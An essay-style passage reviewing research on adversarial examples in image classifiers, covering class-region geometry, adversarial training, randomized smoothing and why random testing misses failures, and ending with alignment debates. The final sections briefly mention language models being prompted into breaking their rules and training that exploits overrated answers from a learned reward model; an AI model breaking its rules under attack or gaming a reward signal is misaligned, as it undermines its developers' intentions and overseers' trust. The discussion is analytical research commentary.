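An earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), avoids the problem with noise. It started from a training image and allowed changes only along a few random directions. Two flat surfaces in D dimensions generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D. So if a search along d random directions usually finds a class, the region of that class has about D − d dimensions. On CIFAR-10, the study found more than 3,000 dimensions for every class, which supports the later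 estimate. But it also found that regions had more dimensions in networks that were more accurate or more robust to blur and noise. Salvatore and colleagues found fewer dimensions in networks that resist attacks, so a low dimension can't be a general sign of reliability.

### Which inputs lie close to a failure

Salvatore and colleagues make the broadest claim, that for an ordinary network every input lies close to the region of every class. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem covers nearly every image in a class and applies to any classifier, but it requires the class to be spread widely through the cube, and real classes are not. Gilmer and colleagues' bound covers typical points on a sphere if the classifier makes some errors there. Superposition gives no general prediction about distance, because the effect of interference depends on which features overlap and how easily small pixel changes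 can activate them.

Superposition and large class regions are compatible. If many strange combinations of features can raise a class's score, many strange images will fall inside its region. Measuring both in the same networks would be a good test of whether one causes the other.

The accounts disagree more about what would help. On the spheres, only a lower error rate moves the errors farther from the data, but adversarial training has made digit classifiers more robust without reducing their ordinary errors. High dimension alone can't easily explain the 18 networks, which all classify the same kind of photographs in the same 3,072 dimensions, yet range in robust accuracy from zero to more than 70 percent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, also says that concentration on spheres probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by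 itself. High dimension allows failures to lie close to every photograph, but whether they do depends largely on the function the network has learned.

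## Whether training can remove the steep directions

In 2018 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed online about whether better training could remove adversarial examples. Yudkowsky predicted that functions found by gradient descent would keep their "weird squiggles", inputs that look typical of the training data but that the function gets wrong. "You cannot iron out the squiggles just by using more computing power", he wrote, at least not in any amount people could obtain. He doubted that Ian Goodfellow, who proposed the linear explanation, would have a competitive method without squiggles by the time anyone was trying to build human-level AI.

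Christiano guessed that a network needs more capacity, and hence more data, to classify every slightly altered photograph correctly than to classify most of them correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both. He also thought AI safety required only a function that never does anything irreversible, even if it makes other errors.

These predictions could both be right if a robust network is possible but requires more resources than anyone can supply. The amount of resources needed therefore matters as much as whether such a network is possible.

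### Room between the classes

No slowly changing function could tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs if the two were very close together in input space. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each training image in four datasets to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset, in the maximum norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

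| Images | Closest pair with different labels | Usual attack budget |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.005 |

Once a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels are set aside, images from different classes in every collection differ by more than twice the change an attacker is allowed to make. No altered image can therefore be within the allowed change of two classes at once. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of images from different classes differs by 54 of the 255 brightness steps in at least one color value, while the attacker may change each value by only 8.

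Yang and colleagues then proved that a gap of this kind leaves room for a classifier that is both accurate and gentle. For two classes A and B whose closest members are 2r apart, the classifier answers "A" when the following function is positive:

f(x) = (distance from x to B − distance from x to A) / 2r.

At any member of A, the first distance is at least 2r and the second is zero, so f is at least 1. Moving x by some amount changes each distance by at most that amount, so the slope of f is at most 1/r. On CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, so an attack of size 0.031 on a member of A leaves f at about 0.7 or more.

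This is a good reply to the claim that accuracy and robustness must conflict. They did conflict for the two Gaussian clouds that Ilyas and colleagues analyzed, but Gaussian clouds overlap, unlike these collections of images.

But the proof doesn't provide a way to find such a function. The formula needs the distance to every possible image in a class. With only the training images, it just copies the label of the nearest one, and pixel distance is a poor guide to what a photograph shows. The maximum norm also makes the gap between classes look large, since two images count as far apart if a single color value differs enough. Yang and colleagues also cite an artificial problem in which finding a robust and accurate classifier takes far more computation than finding an accurate one. Yudkowsky's prediction could therefore hold even though a gentle solution exists.

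### Why ordinary training prefers a fragile network

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that ordinary training can produce a non-robust network even when a robust one exists. They studied networks with one hidden layer of rectifiers, trained on images that are nearly at right angles to one another.

Suppose there are 100 training images, 50 of vehicles and 50 of animals. Each is a list of 10,000 numbers with a Euclidean norm of 100, and all are at right angles to each other, so any two are about 141 apart. A robust network can give each image its own unit, which stays off unless the input contains at least half of that image. To change the network's answer for an image of a truck, an attacker has to remove half of the image, which is a change of norm 50.

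Another network has only two units. One adds up how much of each vehicle image the input contains, and the other does the same for the animals. This network also labels all 100 images correctly. But an attacker can take a vehicle image, subtract 1 percent of every vehicle image from it, and add 1 percent of every animal image. The vehicle score falls from 1 to 0.5 and the animal score rises from 0 to 0.5, so the two are tied. This change has a norm of only 10.

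Training prefers the two-unit network because it needs smaller weights. Vardi and colleagues analyzed gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once such a network labels every training example correctly, gradient flow with the usual losses keeps enlarging the weights, and their proportions approach those of a solution to this problem:

minimize ‖θ‖² subject to y·f(θ, x) ≥ 1 for every training example,

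where y is 1 for vehicles and −1 for animals. (The result may satisfy only the first-order conditions for a minimum, so it need not be the best solution.) In the example, the squared weights of the two-unit network can add up to as little as 0.28, while those of the robust network above add up to about 200. For a linear classifier, small weights with a fixed margin do put the boundary far from the data. In a network with hidden units, they can have the opposite effect.

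With m training images of norm √d, the proof gives a change of order √(d/m) that makes the network misclassify an image, although some networks can withstand changes of order √d. The same change, added or subtracted, works on every training image and on every network that gradient flow could converge to, however wide the network is.

That proof covers only attacks on the training images, and it generally requires fewer training images than pixels. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both limits by replacing the single images with k clusters of images. The networks label new images correctly, yet a change of order √(d/k) fools them on nearly all of those images. This change depends only on where the clusters are, so the same change fools two networks trained on different samples, as in the 2013 transfer experiment. The networks in this setting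 are fragile even though they generalize well, whereas Tanay and Griffin attributed badly placed boundaries to overfitting.

### Finer labels and different units

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proved that ordinary gradient descent, with finite steps and a finite training time, reaches almost exactly the two-unit solution. Each hidden unit learns an average of all the clusters in its class. The proof assumes that the number of pixels is at least of order k¹⁰. For ten clusters, that would be about ten billion pixels, ignoring constant factors, which is far more than the images in any dataset have.

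In more realistic experiments, they merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and trained one network on the two group labels and another on the original ten. The network trained on ten labels was more robust on the two-group task, and the same happened when they sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. They also proved that, with a label for each cluster, gradient descent learns a separate direction for each and becomes as robust as the data allow. Fragile networks could fit those finer labels too, but here the bias of gradient descent favors robust ones.

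Finer labels can't fully solve the problem, because ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already train on all ten labels and still have a robust accuracy of about zero against perturbations of up to 8/255. Each label may still cover many kinds of picture, but nobody has a list of them.

The choice of unit also matters. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced the rectifier with a polynomial version and proved that gradient flow then finds a robust network on similar clusters. The vehicle example suggests why. Raising each response to a power shrinks a response of 0.01 but leaves a response of 1 unchanged, so many faint patterns no longer add up to much. The bias towards fragile solutions therefore depends on the combination of data, design and training method, and changing any of them might remove it.

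Even when training converges to the most robust solution, it may do so slowly. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network with two rectifiers and two training points, at −1 and 1, with opposite labels. The most robust boundary is at 0. They proved that gradient descent approaches this boundary, but the remaining error shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps. Halving the error therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million.

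The slowness does little harm in this tiny problem. The boundary's position is roughly c/ln(t), where t is the number of training steps and c is a constant set by the starting weights. If c is 0.5, the boundary is at about 0.07 after a thousand steps, and both points have at least 93 percent of the best possible distance. Smorodinsky and colleagues expect larger networks to converge no faster, which is plausible, but they haven't shown that the error in those networks is large enough to matter.

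### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training changes the training objective so that a fragile network no longer counts as a good solution. Mądry and colleagues made it standard to treat this as a min-max problem, in which the attacker maximizes the loss within the budget and the trainer minimizes that maximum. For each batch of images, the program first runs projected gradient descent against the current weights to find damaging changes. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, with their original labels. The next batch needs new attacks because the network has changed. With a ten-step attack, each update takes ten gradients with respect to the images and one with respect to the weights, so it requires about eleven times as much computation as an ordinary update. Some versions also train on the original images. Durgule, for example, gave equal weight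 to the loss on ordinary and attacked images.

Yang and colleagues compared several training methods on CIFAR-10. They measured steepness by searching near each test image for the largest ratio of change in the network's output to change in the image, then averaging the ratios. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a network's outputs on an image and on its altered version. Dropout switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting.

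| Training | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 426 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 80.7% | 25.3% | 21.3% | 29 |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% | 26 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 13 |
| TRADES with dropout | 84.7% | 78.8% | 52.3% | 8 |

Adversarial training reduced the network's steepness near test images by a factor of about 16. On part of ImageNet the reduction was more than a hundredfold, though with perturbations limited to little more than one brightness step. Steepness depends on the scale of the scores, so it can't predict robustness by itself. The gradient penalty produced nearly the same steepness as adversarial training but half the robust accuracy.

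After adversarial training, the network withstood the attack on 93.5 percent of its training images but only 43.5 percent of new ones. Gradient descent can therefore find a function that is gentle around most of the 50,000 training images, but the function is often still steep around images it wasn't trained on.

This supports Christiano's emphasis on data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalize, and it stresses the amount of training data. Yang and colleagues also cite a proof that even a linear classifier can need more examples to be robust than to be accurate. Dropout helps for the same reason as in ordinary training, though not with every method. It raised the robust accuracy of TRADES on house numbers from 54.4 to 62.4 percent in one setting, but slightly lowered that of plain adversarial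 training on CIFAR-10.

### What more computing power and data have bought

Researchers have since tried Christiano's recipe, training much larger networks and supplementing the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with tens of millions of images from generative models. The best robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from about 66 percent in 2020 to about 74 percent by 2024, and the 2024 network labeled about 94 percent of unaltered images correctly. On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, the best robust networks by then labeled around 60 percent of images correctly under attack and just under 80 percent without one. The best ordinary networks reach about 99 percent on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 90 percent on ImageNet, so robustness still comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images.

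Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the CIFAR-10 network that reached 74 percent robust accuracy, also studied how robust accuracy grows with network size, data and computing power. Their fitted curves rise slowly and level off at about 90 percent. They concluded that scaling alone would be an impractical way to improve much on their result. They also showed people some of the images that had fooled the network, and estimated that human accuracy on attacked images would level off near 90 percent too. Some of the attacks had changed the image so much that the original label was no longer correct.

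Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher known for breaking published defenses, said in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that the field had produced more than nine thousand papers in ten years and made very limited progress. In his plot of the best CIFAR-10 results, robust accuracy rose steadily until 2020 and then leveled off for the next four years. He suggested that the problem may have been too hard, since the attacker has full access to the network and control of every pixel.

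Carlini also showed how unreliable reported accuracy can be. A defense from a leading security conference was 92 percent accurate on ordinary images and 100 percent accurate on a sample of images under its makers' own attack. An attack that improves accuracy must be going in the wrong direction, so Carlini reversed it by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5 percent.

Since 2020, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 66 to 74 percent, which removed almost a quarter of the remaining failures. This is more progress than Carlini's summary suggests, and it came from the ingredients Christiano named. Yudkowsky's prediction also holds so far, because about a quarter of the test images can still be attacked successfully with changes that people barely notice. In March 2026 Salvatore and colleagues judged that networks were still nowhere near as robust as human vision, and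 even their most robust networks had class regions with far more dimensions than photographs do. If the scaling curves are right, more of the same training will reduce the squiggles slowly and at great expense.

### Outside the training budget

Adversarial training makes a function less sensitive only to the changes that the training attack could make. Durgule's clothing classifier, for example, lost most of its robustness when changes were allowed to be twice as large as in training. Training against larger changes raises the size at which robustness fails, but it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs somewhat.

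The budget also restricts how a change can be spread across the image. With a limit of 8/255 per color value, the largest allowed change to a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean norm of 1.74. Turning a single pixel from black to white has nearly the same norm, 1.73, but it changes each of the pixel's three color values by about 32 times the limit. The training attack therefore never tries this change. A person would hardly care about one odd pixel, but nothing in the training goal guarantees that the network will ignore it.

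Sometimes the gentleness does extend further in a sensible way. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an attack by Mądry and colleagues on an adversarially trained digit classifier, using changes measured in the Euclidean norm. The classifier's accuracy held up until the changes reached a norm of about 4, whereas distortions of about 1.6 defeated a digit network in 2013. At that larger size, many of the changes made sense to people. The attack removed part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4 or a 7, or erased the left side of an 8 to make a 3. Some meaningless speckle remained, and Mądry and colleagues warned that other kinds of attack could still succeed.

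### Averaging over noise

Randomized smoothing is a different approach, and the resulting classifier is provably smooth. The system adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Averaging over the noise produces a gently sloping function however steep the underlying network is, because a small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, and the new distribution overlaps almost entirely with the old one.

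Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, and let p be the share of all possible noisy copies that get the winning label. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if p is above one half, no change with a Euclidean norm smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is again the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The worst case is a network whose boundary is a flat surface facing the attacker. Moving the image a distance s towards it lowers p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ), which reaches one half exactly when s = R.

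With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. If p is 0.9, R falls to 0.64. The slope of p is at most 0.4/σ, which is 0.8 here, for any underlying network.

Nobody can compute p exactly, so the system estimates it from a sample. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, then p is at least 0.933 with 99.9 percent confidence, and the certified radius is 0.75. Certifying a larger radius takes more copies, often many thousands per image. More noise also gives a larger radius for the same p, but it hides the details the network needs to tell classes apart, so p falls. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of test images at a radius of 0.5.

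The guarantee is weaker in the maximum norm, because changing each of an image's d values by ε produces a change with a Euclidean norm of ε√d. A radius of 1.16 covers changes of up to 5 brightness steps per value on a CIFAR-10 image, but less than one step on a 224 by 224 color photograph. Smoothing can remove steepness from the final function even when the network itself is steep, but it reduces accuracy and speed, and it works only within the certified distance.

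### Attacks that also change human judgments

All these methods aim to keep a network's label fixed within some distance of an input, which assumes that a person's label would also stay fixed. Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo tested that assumption in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, which *Ironing Out the Squiggles* discusses at length. They adversarially trained networks on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, limiting the changes to a Euclidean norm of 1, 3 or 10. They then attacked these networks with changes of norm up to 30 and showed the altered photographs to people for up to 0.8 seconds.

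When an attack made the robust network switch from one category to another, people's answers tended to switch too. Random changes of norm 30 had no effect on people. Human perception, like a network, therefore responds much more strongly to some small changes than to others of the same size.

Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by a norm of about 130, and a change with a norm of 30, spread evenly over a photograph, shifts each value by about 20 of the 255 brightness steps. In the GoogLeNet example from 2014, a change with a norm of at most 2.7 was enough to alter the label. Ordinary networks are thus far steeper than people in their worst directions, but people have some steep directions too. The people tested saw each photograph for less than a second, and may have been harder to mislead with more time.

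Davis takes this as a sign that training may be able to remove the steep directions, since an attack on a robust network increasingly has to change what the picture looks like. That is a reasonable reading for the changes Gaziv and colleagues tested, but a robust network can be sensitive to some of the same small changes as a person and still be sensitive to others that don't affect people.

The result also lowers the standard that a learned function should have to meet. Yang and colleagues measured the distance between real images of different classes, which suggests a wide region in which the label should never change. Gaziv and colleagues found that a much smaller change to an image, in a well-chosen direction, can change the label a person gives it. A classifier that agreed perfectly with people would change its label there too, so a different label after a perturbation of norm 30 may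 be correct, though it is still an error after one of norm 2.7 that nobody can see.

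## Why ordinary testing misses these failures

Training can make a network less steep, but even the most robust image classifiers still have steep directions near many ordinary images. Developers want to find these directions before anyone else does. The usual way to check a product is to test it on a sample of cases and assume that it behaves much the same in the cases between them, which works well for bridges. Neural networks also behave as assumed in most of those cases, but sampling hardly ever finds the exceptions.

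### A bridge tested at two loads

Suppose a bridge sags 10 millimeters under a 10-tonne load and 20 millimeters under a 20-tonne load, and its engineers know that each extra tonne adds at most 1.5 millimeters. They can conclude, without testing it, that a 15-tonne load will make the bridge sag between 12.5 and 17.5 millimeters. They could not conclude this from continuity alone, because a continuous curve through the same two points could reach a meter at 15 tonnes.

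Safety factors also depend on the assumption that a lighter load is never more dangerous than a heavier one. If a bridge holds 100 tonnes in a test and the posted limit is 40, its safety factor is 2.5, and that one test covers every load below 100.

In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), the computer scientist David Parnas argued that software engineers can't assume that small changes in input will cause correspondingly small changes in output. Systems described by continuous functions always behave this way, so he wrote that such a system "can contain no hidden surprises". Early digital machines were not continuous, but they had so few states that engineers could test every one. Software is not continuous and has too many states to test exhaustively, and Parnas thought that no improvement in technology would change this.

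Parnas's account of continuous functions as free of surprises also assumes that their slope is moderate. That assumption is reasonable for girders and amplifiers within their normal operating range, but not for a neural network. The network's scores are continuous, but they can change so steeply that an invisible change to an image of a truck makes the network label it an ostrich.

Networks are closer to what Parnas called hybrid systems, such as an electrical circuit with a few diodes. Each diode has a small number of states, and the circuit behaves continuously within each combination of states, so engineers can analyze the combinations one by one. A rectifier in a network is much like a diode, since it is either on or off. But a network with 1,000 rectifiers has up to 2^1000 combinations (about 10^301), which is too many to analyze this way.

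Testing more inputs doesn't solve the problem either. The load on a bridge can be described by a single number, but a CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers. Trying only two values for each, in every combination, would take about 10^925 tests.

### Networks that look stable

In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared random changes with attacks on the same images. They split CIFAR-10 and two other datasets into pairs of classes and trained a small network on each pair. For each correctly classified image, they moved in a straight line along the gradient, up to a Euclidean distance of 5, and recorded the shortest change that flipped the label. They then tried 2,000 random changes to the same image, scaled to several times the length of the successful attack. They tested two existing ImageNet networks the same way.

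The table gives their results on test images. The last two columns show the share of attackable images whose label flipped under at least one of the 2,000 random changes.

| Images | Numbers per image | Attack succeeds | Random changes 5 times as long | Random changes 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 784 | 53.01% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.00% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
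| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 89.96% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | not measured | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.07% | not measured | 1.4% |

Of the images on which ResNet50 could be fooled, 97.5 percent kept their label through all 2,000 random changes, even though each was about ten times as large as a change that fooled the network. Sutton and colleagues call this the "paradox of apparent stability". Loading a bridge to ten times a dangerous weight would reveal its weakness, but random changes of this size usually did not reveal the network's.

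Random changes worked better on small images, but they took many attempts. Of the random changes ten times as long as the adversarial change, 4.15 percent flipped the label of one CIFAR-10 cat image and 0.2 percent flipped the label of one airplane image.

### Noise and the distance to the border

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give a formula that explains most of this. Suppose the border between two labels is flat and lies at distance d from an image. A tester adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation s to every number in the image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the border matters, and that part also has standard deviation s, however many numbers the image contains. The noise crosses the border when this part exceeds d, so the error rate is

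p = Φ(−d/s), which gives d = −s · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ(z) is again the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The same arithmetic gave the certified distance for randomized smoothing, but here it locates the border of the network itself.

A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so with s = 0.1 a typical noise vector has length 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. If the network misclassifies 1 percent of the noisy copies, the border is only about 0.23 away. As in the linear classifiers discussed earlier, random noise is long overall but moves the image very little in any one direction.

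If the border is 0.5 away, the error rate falls to about one in 3.5 million. At a distance of 1.0, it is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. A computer testing a billion noisy copies per second would need about four million years, on average, to find one error. Yet an attacker could reach a border at that distance by changing each number in the photograph by about two thirds of a brightness step.

Passing many noise tests is therefore weak evidence that no errors lie nearby. If a tester tries 1,000 noisy copies at s = 0.1 and sees no errors, the true error rate is below 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, so a flat border must be at least 0.27 away. A million tests without an error would raise that minimum distance only to 0.45.

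Real borders are not exactly flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1 percent errors, then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the formula's prediction. The formula was least accurate for an adversarially trained network, whose errors were somewhat farther away than predicted. In one ImageNet example, noise with s = 0.08 made a network label a photograph of a panda "miniature poodle" once in a thousand tries. The formula puts the poodle border at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found an image labeled as a poodle at 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong label found a different one at 0.024, so even a good estimate for one label can miss a much closer error.

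Ford and colleagues did not need to assume a flat border for the noisy copies themselves. A classical theorem about normal distributions implies that if a network misclassifies a share p of the copies, with p below one half, at least half of them lie within −s · Φ⁻¹(p) of an error. A flat border makes the median distance to an error exactly this large, and no arrangement of the errors can make it larger. Finding errors in noise therefore proves that typical noisy images have errors nearby, but finding none proves very little about whether errors are nearby.

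### How much the flat border explains

Sutton and colleagues proved a similar result for random changes drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ around an image. If a flat border lies at distance ε, and the image has n numbers, the chance of crossing it is at most

½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

On CIFAR-10, the theorem implies that a random change ten times as long as the attack has at most a one in ten million chance of flipping an image, so 2,000 tries should flip fewer than one image in 5,000. In the experiment, they flipped 40.57 percent of the attackable images. The theorem explains why random changes are much weaker than chosen ones, but it greatly overstates how weak they are for these networks.

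One likely reason is that the attack searched in only one direction, so the nearest error may have been closer than it seemed. If the border was really half as far away, about 0.3 percent of the random changes would cross it, so at least one of 2,000 tries would almost always do so. Borders that curve towards the image could have the same effect.

A gap between the data and the border makes the weakness harder to find with random changes. Sutton and colleagues show this with two classes that each fill half of a ball of radius 1. The flat faces are parallel, 2ε apart, and the border runs midway between them. In high dimensions nearly every point lies very close to its flat face, so an attack only slightly longer than ε works on nearly all of them. When ε is zero, random changes also flip a steady share of the points, however many dimensions there are. But if ε is 0.05 and the points have 150,528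 coordinates, a random change of length 2.5, fifty times the distance from a face to the border, typically moves a point only 0.006 towards or away from the border. The chance that it flips the label is at most about two in a hundred trillion.

The two papers differ on whether training with noise helps. Sutton and colleagues found that it left CIFAR-10 networks about as attackable as before and greatly reduced their accuracy, while Ford and colleagues found a moderate gain in robustness. Part of the difference may come from how robustness was measured. Sutton and colleagues count an image as attackable if any change up to a length of 5 works, so moving the decision boundary from a distance of 0.5 to 1 from the image would barely affect their count, even though an attack would then need a larger change.

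Sutton and colleagues also argue that defenses based on random noise, including randomized smoothing, would need exponentially many samples to find a single flip. This is a good objection to using noise to detect weaknesses in an existing network, but it matters less for smoothing, which doesn't depend on finding flips and certifies only a distance much shorter than the noise.

### Adversarial examples as faults in the input

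Engineers test fault tolerance by causing faults of increasing strength and recording how performance declines. Ideally, it declines gradually for every type of fault. Most such studies of neural networks used internal faults, such as dead units, and the connectionists relied on the same kind of evidence. In *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018) proposed applying the same test to the input, with adversarial perturbations as one type of fault alongside noise, rotation and distortion.

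They measured performance by mutual information, the number of bits that a network's answer gives about the true label. On their test set of house numbers, a perfect classifier would provide 3.2 bits and a useless one would provide none. Before any fault, a network trained with a penalty on large weights provided about 2.50 bits, with 90 percent accuracy, and one trained without the penalty provided about 2.75 bits, with 94 percent accuracy.

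The reason for counting bits is that strong attacks can change what an image shows. One attack pushed every 0 towards 1, every 1 towards 2, and so on. As its strength increased, accuracy fell to zero and stayed there, but the information fell and then rose to the full 3.2 bits, because the altered images had come to resemble the new digits. Accuracy counted the network's answers as errors even though they were right for the altered images. Counting bits can also mislead, because a network that read every unaltered 1 as a 7 and every 7 as a 1, but was otherwise perfect, would still score 3.2 bits.

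Both networks tolerated random noise better than any other fault, losing almost nothing until the noise was very strong. Under the attack that shifted each digit, the network with the weight penalty declined more gradually and lost about 0.50 bits at its worst point, compared with 0.75 for the other. Two networks and 1,000 images are weak evidence for a general rule about weight penalties. But the proposal defines graceful failure in a way that people can test on inputs, and the definition requires a gradual decline under chosen faults as well as random ones.

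Suppose a classifier's decision border is flat and lies 0.5 away from an image. As the level of random noise rises from 0.2 to 0.4 to 1.0, the error rate rises gradually, from 0.6 to 11 to 31 percent. A change aimed straight at the border does nothing at a length of 0.49 and succeeds every time at 0.51. So networks do fail gradually under random noise, but their error rates under that noise give almost no warning that a small targeted change can make them fail suddenly.

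Parnas also considered software designed to fail gracefully, or "fail-soft". He had seen it succeed only where engineers could predict the likely failures from past experience, component failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and missing a deadline did no lasting harm. When an attacker chooses the inputs, engineers can no longer rely on past experience to predict the likely failures. Attacks that transfer between separately trained networks also make a backup network's failures less independent of the original's.

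### Blur, fog and snow

Most disturbances in camera images are neither random noise nor attacks. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested how models that answer questions about images handle 49 kinds of change, such as blur, fog, compression and rotation, most at three severities. On a set of questions that depend heavily on the picture, seeing the image raised accuracy by an average of 46.7 percentage points. Mild changes removed 1.6 percent of that benefit, moderate ones 4.0 percent and severe ones 9.7 percent.

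Other recent tests also show moderate losses. In *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), 23 models answered questions about driving videos, and their accuracy fell on average by 9.5 points in snow, 8.9 in rain, 8.7 in fog and 6.4 at night. These results support the idea that networks fail gracefully under conditions that nobody chose to fool them. But the tissue-slide classifiers that Mouton and colleagues tested lost most of their accuracy on blurred and noisy images.

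The averages also hide some abrupt failures. *COD10K-C* (2026) tested networks that find camouflaged objects, and the performance of two dropped sharply between the third and fourth of five blur levels. In Saxena and colleagues' tests, severe upsampling, a form of image resizing, lowered scores by up to 34 points, whereas severe darkening lowered them by only 1.6.

In one family of models, glass blur, which imitates a view through textured glass, did the most damage at its mildest setting, contrary to the assumption behind safety factors. It lowered scores by 7.0 points at that setting, 5.6 at the middle one and 4.1 at the most severe. A developer who tested only the most severe setting would have underestimated the damage from the mildest.

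The drop in accuracy can also understate how many answers change. Under mild glass blur, one model got wrong 11.7 percent of the questions it had previously answered correctly, but its accuracy fell by only about 8 percentage points because some of its wrong answers became right.

Ford and colleagues found a more extreme case by accident. Their ImageNet network, trained on noisy images, was 57 percent accurate under severe noise but 10 percent accurate on published copies of the noisy images that had been saved as JPEG files. People can hardly see the difference, and nobody had designed the compression to fool a network. Severe JPEG compression alone lowered accuracy by less than one point for the models in Saxena and colleagues' detailed results, so testing each disturbance separately might not have revealed the problem.

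Resistance to adversarial attacks doesn't guarantee resistance to ordinary image corruptions. In Ford and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 network better at handling blur and noise but worse at handling fog and changes in contrast. Under the most severe contrast change, its accuracy was 55.3 percent, compared with 85.7 percent for an ordinarily trained network.

Noise tests can still expose a false claim of robustness. Several published defenses had seemed to work only because they denied attacks a usable gradient, and Ford and colleagues found that none of these made networks more accurate on noisy images. Failing this test is a reason to suspect a defense, but passing it doesn't rule out an error at a distance of 1.0 from every photograph, which takes a deliberate search to find.

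## What happens when an optimizer searches the input space

An error that random testing would take millions of years to find does little harm unless something searches for it. A hostile user searches on purpose, by trying inputs until one works. A training process can search without anyone intending it to, if it rewards a system for getting high scores from a learned function. A planner that scores many plans with a learned function and carries out the highest-scoring one can also find such errors, because a plan whose score is far too high will beat better plans.

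Even picking the best of a random sample is a search. Suppose a learned function scores answers correctly except for one bad answer in 10,000, which it rates above all the others. A single random answer is bad 0.01 percent of the time, but the highest-scoring of 10,000 random answers is bad 63 percent of the time.

### Alignment without an adversary

Pope argues in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that alignment usually doesn't involve such a search. A security method that blocks 99 percent of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers learn which ones get through. Gradient descent doesn't adapt in this way, so using a training method that gives an AI good values 99 percent of the time won't make the method more likely to fail the next time.

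Pope makes an exception for users. In 2023, ChatGPT behaved as OpenAI intended in the vast majority of ordinary conversations but quickly failed against a clever prompter. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), training a language model against an attacker model greatly reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, but not to zero. Pope argues that these attacks come from users, and that ChatGPT doesn't steer ordinary conversations towards inputs that would make it break its own rules.

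He also argues that good values can't require perfect robustness, because people don't have it. Extreme pain, starvation or exhaustion could make anyone act badly, but nobody concludes that all people have bad values. Pope cares about whether a person or an AI moves towards such inputs or away from them. People try hard to avoid being tortured into betraying their principles. An AI that knew it was vulnerable, and wanted to avoid successful attacks, would likewise take precautions. Pope thinks such an AI would be far easier to build than one that no input could break.

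Pope acknowledges that a misaligned AI could itself become an adversary. But an AI that doesn't exist yet can't interfere with today's training, so he thinks researchers should concentrate on never creating one.

The comparison with people is a good reply to the claim that a single adversarial example proves bad values. It gives less reason to think an AI could avoid such inputs, because the AI would have to recognize them first. People know when they are starving, but an image classifier often gives an adversarial image a confident wrong label, and nothing in its output marks the image as unusual. An AI that also couldn't recognize these inputs could still take general precautions, such as staying in familiar situations or asking for a second opinion, but it couldn't avoid the particular inputs that make it fail.

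### Training against a learned score

Pope's argument is also weaker when the training target is itself a learned function. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, people compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates an answer, training reinforces that answer just as it would a good one. Pope notes that developers often don't know the exact shape of these learned reward functions.

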